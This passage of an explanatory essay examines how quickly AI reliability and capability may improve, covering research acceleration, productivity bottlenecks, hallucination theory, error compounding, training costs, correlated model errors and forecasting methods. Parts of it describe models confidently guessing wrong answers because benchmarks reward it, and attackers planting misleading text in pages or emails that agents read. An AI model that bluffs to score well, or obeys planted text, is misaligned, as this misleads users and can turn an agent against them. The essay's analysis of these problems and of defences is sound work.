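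$$c + xs = 2(c + s), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If the two contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in methods is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$, where $L$ is the researchers' labour and $K$ is the computing power for experiments. If $K$ stays the same, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour.

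Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's employees informally estimate about 12 times. The two estimates are strikingly close, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and several of Cotra's assumptions are guesses.

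The loop keeps speeding up only if better tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Suppose each improvement takes 20% more work than the last. If each one also makes researchers 30% faster, the time between improvements shrinks by about 8% every round. If each one makes them only 10% faster, that time grows by about 9% every round, and progress slows down even though the tools keep getting better.

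### Where the extra work piles up

Researchers outside the AI companies have found that much of the gain from AI coding tools is lost before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

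| What the developers produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Released versions of software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps had not risen in any. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

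Their explanation is that people still have to review code and decide what to release, and AI output can't easily replace this work. They measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, and estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what that means. If $A$ is the AI's output and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1, final output is

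$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If human effort stays at 1 and the AI's output rises without limit, final output $Y$ rises by at most about 26%, to $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$.

A study of whole companies supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that coding agents increased the amount of new code by 30%. The number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. The reviewers were noticing faults, but this took up much of the time the agents had saved.

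Scientists have a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 of them and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI can suggest a new drug in minutes, but it doesn't speed up the growth of the cells used to test it.

These results seem to conflict with the assessment by METR, which found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra's square-root formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so extra labour always helps. If labour and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as the inputs in Demirer and colleagues' study, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause,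 AI research must be much less prone to bottlenecks than ordinary software development. This is plausible because AI researchers can test many of their ideas on a computer and score the results automatically.

The two kinds of study also measure different stages of the work. METR mostly tested models on tasks with clear answers, which a model can do well on long before it becomes a product people can rely on. Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains at the early stages and smaller gains later. A company could therefore double its progress on benchmarks while making much slower progress on faults that people have to find by hand.

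Bottlenecks can ease as tools improve. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers in early 2025, but that newer ones speed them up. METR can no longer measure the effect well with its original method, partly because some programmers refuse to do certain work without AI. If models become able to review code as reliably as people do, more of the early gains should reach users. But an unreliable reviewer wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because someone would have to check its reviews.

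### Improvement and adoption

A technology can work well for decades before most people use it for what it does best. Inventors developed practical electric motors in the late 19th century, but motors took about 50 years to transform factories, according to a 2024 account in Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor brought little benefit, and the large gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Motors improved in those years, but much of the delay came from the need to reorganize factories.

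In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take a similar course. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but people, organisations and laws change much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve very quickly.

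Language models have spread faster than electric motors did. People can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory, and agents can use software designed for people. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of their new functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) with AI, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. But wide use doesn't guarantee large benefits. The least experienced programmers used AI the most, while the productivity gains went to experienced ones, perhaps because they could tell when the code was wrong.

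The speed of adoption is therefore weak evidence of a technology's quality. A hospital may avoid a language model because it makes too many mistakes, or because nobody has settled who is responsible when it makes one. Better models would solve only the first problem.

Adoption also affects improvement, because developers learn from failures in use. If hospitals wait until a model is dependable, its developers will see few of the mistakes it makes there, and it may take longer to become dependable in hospitals. Self-driving car companies were able to find mistakes before their cars were dependable by putting a person behind the wheel. A hospital could similarly let doctors make every decision, record what a model would have done, and study the disagreements. This costs more than using doctors alone, and at first it doesn't help patients.

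## Arguments that language models' errors will persist

Some researchers argue that language models will keep making certain errors no matter how many mistakes developers correct. Their arguments lead to different predictions. An error may become extremely rare even if nobody can eliminate it. An error may also last for years if developers have no reason to fix it, even when they could do so next month.

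### Is hallucination mathematically inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that no amount of training can free a language model from hallucination. They made three assumptions:

- every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could in principle work out;
- a language model is a computer program that always produces an answer;
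- the model learns only from examples of questions paired with their correct answers.

A model hallucinates, by their definition, if it gets even one question wrong.

The proof starts with a numbered list of models, which includes every stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. Xu and colleagues then imagine a world in which the correct answer to each question differs from the answer of the model with the same number, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. They strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 10, for example, differs from the answers of the first ten models. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it, and every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

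The proof is valid, but its hypothetical truths are chosen to contradict the models' answers. It shows that for any list of models, some possible set of truths would make every model wrong, not that the actual truths are such a set. The same proof works for a pocket calculator, since there is a possible world in which its sums are wrong, yet people don't trust calculators less because of it.

Xu and colleagues also give real-world examples of tasks that take more computing time than a language model has, such as listing all of the more than one billion 30-letter strings that use only A and B. But a model can decline such a task or write a program to do it. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their most general theorem does not cover models with search engines or other outside sources of information. Most popular chatbots now have such sources.

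The best reply to the theorem is that the errors can be rare. Suppose prompts become half as common with each extra word, so that half of all prompts have one word, a quarter have two, and so on. A model that gets every prompt longer than 20 words wrong is wrong about infinitely many prompts, but only about one in a million of the prompts users send will be that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can bring the chance of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the true answers are.

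The method Suzuki and colleagues describe is no more practical than the imagined world of Xu and colleagues. It memorises the training examples, and even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character prompts. Suzuki and colleagues used it to make a logical point, and real models need far less data because language has patterns. Both theorems are true, but neither can be used to work out how often a chatbot will give voters the wrong polling date, which requires a test.

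### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute false answers to how developers train and grade models. Developers first train a base model to imitate a huge body of text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage produces false statements even if all the text is true, and that the second gives models an incentive to keep making them.

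Their account of the initial training links writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and uses the base model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements when it writes is then at least

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

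where $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Ordinary training makes $\delta$ small. If a model knows nothing about certain people's birthdays, it can't sort true dates from false ones better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes the middle term small too. The model's error rate on those birthdays will be close to 100%.

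The result is simpler for facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays that appear once, but a large number of them suggests that many other birthdays never appeared at all. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is about 20%.

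Other errors have different causes, and developers have already removed some. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Such models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters harder to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

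Kalai and colleagues also argued that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a list of known answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. In their view, assistants keep guessing because most tests reward it. On an ordinary test, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth seemed to give less credit for it than for a reasonable answer containing some false statements.

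Their remedy is to take off points for wrong answers and tell the model so. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and "I don't know" earns zero, a model that has a chance $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)L$$

by answering. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, it pays to answer when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

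*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which followed their study and appeared in Nature in 2026, gives results for two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The table adds the points per 100 questions that the models would score under different penalties.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
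| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

On an ordinary test, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With any of these penalties, it scores much lower than the other model, and both score below a program that never answers. The comparison is a little harsh, because nobody had told the models that they would lose points for wrong answers.

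The Nature study also tested a simple way to reduce guessing on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of all questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. But right answers fell too, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, answering twice improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers that they tried. With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.

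Some testers now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In October 2026 it revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy. But a model can still do well on such a test by knowing more, without getting better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in late 2025 even though, when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. The previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, got only 36% of the questions right but guessed far less often.

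If Kalai and colleagues are right, language models will keep hallucinating as long as developers reward guessing. Developers could stop rewarding it, but GPT-5-mini left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered, and many customers would find that annoying. Penalizing wrong answers also works only if a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found uneven progress on this. A search tool can supply some missing facts, but when a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or leave the question unanswered.

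### Do small errors add up?

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that this makes long answers unreliable. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out the argument, if each token has a chance $e$ of being a mistake, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains no mistakes is

$$(1-e)^n$$

The calculation is the same as for the 100-step job. If $e$ is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has no mistakes 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has none only about once in 22,000 attempts.

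Even if the formula is right, long answers can still succeed, because $e$ can decrease. Halving it roughly doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of success. So success rates could drop exponentially as tasks get longer, as in Ord's half-life model, while the length of task that agents can do still doubles every few months.

The formula also seems to leave out harmless mistakes and mistakes the agent corrects, which are probably common. If every mistake made the task fail, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time would have to make only about seven mistakes per million tokens. That is hard to believe of systems that get so many simple facts wrong.

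Some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates tokens by how strongly they depend on distant parts of the text. If only 50 of an answer's 1,000 tokens can ruin it, an error rate of 0.1% per token leaves a 95% chance of success, compared with 37% if any of the 1,000 could. There are also many good ways to write most sentences, so an unexpected word isn't necessarily a mistake.

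LeCun's formula treats mistakes as independent, but each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so one mistake can make others more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models often got the last digit of a long multiplication wrong, although it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. They did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation is that a model can detect that its answer so far is wrong, and then makes more mistakes because wrong text usually follows wrong text.

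*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a rough formula for this effect. If the error rate at the first step is $q$ and earlier mistakes raise later error rates by a factor that depends on $c$, the rate at step $t$ is about

$$q(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $q$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 0.05, the error rate at step 50 is about 1.1%, or 11 times the starting rate. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has fitted the formula to data. The effect begins only after a first mistake, so it makes bad answers worse and harder to correct but doesn't change the chance of an answer with no mistakes.

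The argument depends mostly on the assumption that mistakes are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes, in its version of the argument, that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for a model that must answer immediately, but current models usually write out their reasoning first, and they can detect a mistake there and start again. Agents can also run a program, read the error message and fix the code. An agent that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes without introducing new ones cuts its effective error rate by 90%.

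Machine-checked proofs are the clearest counterexample to LeCun's argument. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects the whole proof if one step is wrong, so his argument implies that language models should have almost no chance of writing long ones. Yet the Google DeepMind system that came within a point of a gold medal at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad wrote most of its solutions in Lean, and language models now produce checked proofs many thousands of lines long. They can do so because the checker catches their mistakes and they try again as often as necessary.

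Most work has no such checker. A program can't confirm that a legal letter will persuade a judge, or that a summary of a meeting left out nothing important, the way it can confirm that a proof is valid. LeCun's argument still applies fairly well to long tasks of this kind, where a model has only its own judgement to catch a mistake.

### The cost of further progress

Training models with more computing power improves them, but the returns diminish. Under the standard scaling laws, which researchers derive from many training runs, a model's prediction error falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time computing power grows by a fixed multiple. If one reduction in error takes ten times as much computing power, the next reduction of the same percentage takes another tenfold increase.

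Spending has grown accordingly. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) puts the cost of the most expensive training run at a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. According to Raffel, leaked documents suggest that OpenAI's training costs have since reached about $10 billion. That figure probably covers much more than one model. If it kept rising fivefold a year, the rate Raffel cites, it would reach $1.25 trillion after three years. That is about 4% of what the United States now produces in a year, so the growth will have to slow at some point.

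Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, compared this with the American space programme. In 1958 NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon. But its share halved within about five years of its peak and never recovered, and nobody went back for the next half century. Anyone extending the trend of the early 1960s would have expected a lunar base. The comparison is weaker because, as Carlini also pointed out, Moon landings earned no money. Language models earn money, so their developers can pay for some of the growth out of sales.

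Better methods offset part of the cost of computing power by making the same amount about 2.8 times as useful each year. If a certain improvement in dependability took a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, better methods alone would take about four and a half years to provide it at that rate.

| What keeps growing | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| Computing power (fivefold a year) and methods | 1.7 years |
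| Computing power alone | 2.9 years |
| Methods alone | 4.4 years |

If spending stopped growing, progress would therefore continue at about 40% of its earlier pace, provided that methods kept improving as fast. Methods might improve more slowly, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new ideas. But chips would keep getting cheaper, which the table doesn't account for. So high costs are a good reason to expect progress to slow eventually, but not to stop.

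Making a model more reliable can also be much cheaper than making it more capable. Answering a question twice and comparing the answers costs perhaps three times as much as answering once, and it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers. A training run ten times larger might remove fewer. This supports Raffel's suggestion that developers should put more effort into smaller models that are already good enough, because users who want several attempts or a separate check will prefer a model that is cheap to run.

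Predictions of a ceiling have a poor record so far. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but Carlini pointed out that nobody knows of a similar law for language models. Carlini had once thought that models trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In March 2025, when OpenAI's expensive new GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than its predecessor on most tests, Carlini thought a plateau might be starting. Models have since improved a great deal, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle to turn up eventually, but had no idea what it would be. Carlini recommended that people who believe in a particular limit name it in advance and change their minds if a model passes it.

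### Copies that fail together

Engineers often make a machine safer by adding backup parts. If each of an airliner's two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the aircraft will lose both about once in 100 million flights. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that affects both engines, such as bad fuel, it will lose both about once in a million flights, or 100 times as often.

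Two copies of the same language model share nearly everything, so if one has learned a false date, the other will probably give the same date. *Beyond Exponential Decay* draws on a distinction between gaps in knowledge, which show up in every attempt, and slips, which vary from one attempt to the next. Asking several times and taking the most common answer therefore helps with reasoning, where many errors are slips, but does little for missing facts. Most of the wrong answers GPT-5 still gave after the double check were errors it had made twice.

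Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. The actual majority of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably also lowered the majority's score. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one.

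As language models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that more accurate models tended to give the same wrong answer more often. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these questions, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. One plausible reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Another is that better models may make only the errors that are hardest to avoid, and so have fewer ways to differ.

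Shared errors are a problem when one language model is used to check another's work, since the checker may miss the mistakes that most need catching. They also affect many people at once. If 1,000 officials each misunderstand a different rule, most of the public will still get good advice on any given rule, but a model that gets one rule wrong will mislead everyone who asks it about that rule.

Copies of an ordinary machine can share a flaw too. Every Comet airliner had the same weakness in its fuselage, so a spare Comet was no protection against it. The usual remedy is a backup that works differently. For a language model, this could be a calculator, an official database, a proof checker or a person who knows the subject.

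### Faults that people look for

Reliability growth depends on failures turning up more or less by chance, as they do when metal fatigue damages an aircraft. But people who attack computer systems can search for a rare fault and use it repeatedly. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in ten million conversations may appear every time for someone who knows how to cause it. Attackers can also strike when a failure would do the most harm, and look for another weakness after engineers fix the first.

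A model's error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to its safety under attack. The risk is greatest for agents, because they read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, some of which may be meant to mislead them. Copies of a model share the same faults, so an attack that works on one agent will often work on every other agent built on that model.

Defences can still improve. AISI's testers took much longer to break newer models. Email spam is a reasonable precedent. Spammers and the people who build filters have adapted to each other for decades, and most people now see little of the spam they are sent. The problem has become tolerable but hasn't gone away, and it is still sensible to distrust an unexpected message that claims to be from your bank.

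Developers can also limit the damage instead of trying to stop every attack. An agent that can read a company's invoices but can't make payments can't be tricked into sending money to a thief. But a person then has to make the payments, so each such restriction reduces the labour the agent saves.

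## How much the historical pattern can tell a forecaster

Theory alone has not settled how long language models' errors will last. A forecaster can instead look at how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, 30% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will too. The forecaster can then adjust that estimate if, say, the cook is unusually good.

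This works for restaurants because people mostly agree on what a restaurant is. A language model belongs to many classes, and the forecast varies greatly depending on which one the forecaster uses.

### Choosing the past cases

Inventions that reached the market are a better comparison for language models than all attempts at invention, because most attempts fail at a stage language models have already passed. Most inventions that reached the market seem to have improved slowly. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that more than 80% of technologies improved by less than 25% a year.

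Cost records vary just as much. The table uses average rates from Farmer and Lafond, who compiled such records for 66 technologies.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2% | About 115 years |
| Typical industrial chemical | 7% | 33 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 23 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 4.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2.7 years |

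A forecaster who classes language models with transistors will expect a tenfold improvement within five years, but one who classes them with chemicals will expect it to take about 33 years. Software seems the natural class, but Farmer and Lafond had no records for it, and Singh and colleagues could only estimate its rate of improvement indirectly.

Earlier AI systems may be the closest match to language models, because their progress was measured in errors instead of dollars. In speech recognition, the word error rate on telephone conversations fell from over 40% in the mid-1990s to 5.9% in 2016, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about 25 years. But this is a single case, and a forecaster who requires a closer resemblance to language models will have fewer past cases to use.

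Language models now have their own track record, which should usually count for more than the history of any class of other technologies. METR's estimates imply that a leading model's failure rate on one-hour software tasks fell from about 23% to 9% in five months. Speech recognition took about ten years to improve by the same amount. The history of other technologies is still useful for questions that this record is too short to settle, such as how far ahead a forecaster can extend a trend.

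### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested how well extending past trends would have forecast technology costs. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including corn, petrol and nuclear power, because the data did not clearly show falling costs. Their results therefore apply only to technologies that are already improving. About three-quarters of the 53 they kept are industrial chemicals or metals.

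They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and $n_t$ is that year's shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of $K$. Their effects are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

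To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends that trend from the latest cost. The variance of the error in the forecast is then roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the years. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows every year.

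Suppose $K$ is 0.1, so that costs typically miss the trend by about 10% in a year, and the forecaster has 20 past changes and is forecasting ten years ahead. The variance is $0.01 \times (10 + 5) = 0.15$, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.39. The standard error is in logarithms, so it corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.39}$, or about 1.5. If the trend points to a cost of $10, the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of being between $6.80 and $14.70.

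Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For many different past dates, they made forecasts from the previous six years of data and compared them with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. Allowing for this raises the factor in the example from 1.5 to about 1.7. They also found some evidence that forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic.

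This is a good result for such a simple method. Some trends changed, but too rarely to make extending them useless. Farmer and Lafond were confident enough to give solar modules only about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be less predictable. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, $K$ was 0.83. A five-year forecast based on its 12 recorded changes would be a 67-fold fall in cost, give or take a factor of nine, so anything from a sevenfold to a 600-fold fall would be unsurprising. But sequencing costs were falling so fast that a factor of nine equaled only about two and a half years of progress. When a technology improves this quickly, a forecaster can be roughly right about when it will reach a given level despite being badly wrong about its level on a given date.

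### What breaks with AI benchmarks

This method is much less suited to AI benchmarks than to costs, because it depends on a stable unit. A dollar per watt means nearly the same thing every year, after adjusting for inflation. Even for costs, Farmer and Lafond had trouble finding units that stay constant, since a television set, for example, is much better than it used to be. AI benchmarks change more, because researchers replace the tasks when they become too easy for models. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the model was the same.

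Many benchmark scores also can't go above 100%. A score that has doubled from 20% to 40% can double only once more. METR's time horizon avoids this problem, since a task can always be longer, but its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A more serious difficulty is that the trend has changed. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more past data, which suggests using the longest record available. For time horizons, the doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, which implies 13-fold growth in two years. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which implies nearly 300-fold growth. A forecaster who used the longest record in early 2025 would have chosen the slower trend and underestimated growth.

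Even a perfect benchmark forecast doesn't establish when a model will be good enough for a job. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the change to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

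### Exponential or S-curve?

It is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from early data. The table compares two logistic curves with the same starting growth rate and ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. It shows each curve's growth rate at each level as a share of the starting rate.

| Level reached | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 95% |

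At level 10, the two growth rates differ by less than 1%. By the time the difference is obvious, the curve with the lower ceiling is already well into its slowdown.

This is one reason why METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons. With data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also saw no sign that growth was slowing. Among models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

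*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve, rather than METR's exponential, to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models in METR's data. Growth on the fitted curve starts to slow at its inflection point, 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a recent model with a horizon of hours counts far more than a 100% error on an old model with a horizon of seconds. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they tested their curve on the same data they used to fit it.

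Ge and colleagues also explained how growth could look exponential for years and then stop. In their second model, a language model's capability is its basic ability multiplied by a factor for how well it reasons step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, so basic ability may level off while reasoning keeps the total growing. They put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. After that, growth would stay exponential only if developers found new breakthroughs. They considered both this account and continued exponential growth plausible.

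Their simple S-curve soon failed. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about two hours, so the curve's ceiling must have been around four hours, or perhaps six on METR's newer tasks. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and in May it estimated 17 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The lower end of the 95% interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, still above either ceiling.

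*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this miss with official forecasts of solar power. Year after year, forecasters expected growth in new installations to level off, but it continued. Alexander agrees that every exponential must end but sees no reason why it should end at the moment someone analyses it.

Still, the failure of one S-curve doesn't show that growth will stay exponential, since a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have passed the same test. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, compares four reasonable models that fit METR's newer data about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

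For someone who has no idea why a trend exists, Alexander suggested Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. If it has lasted $T$ years, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

$$\frac{s}{T+s}$$

Counting from 2019, rapid progress in AI has lasted about seven years, so the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more. The faster growth since early 2024 has lasted only about three years, so the chance that it ends within two more is 40%. The estimate depends on which trend the forecaster chooses, which is the reference class problem again. The rule also leaves out things that forecasters know, such as the cost of building the data centres that further growth would need.

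### How recent forecasts fared

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

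| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
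| Longest 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gave two main reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, even though it adds only two points.

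Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own forecast of AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

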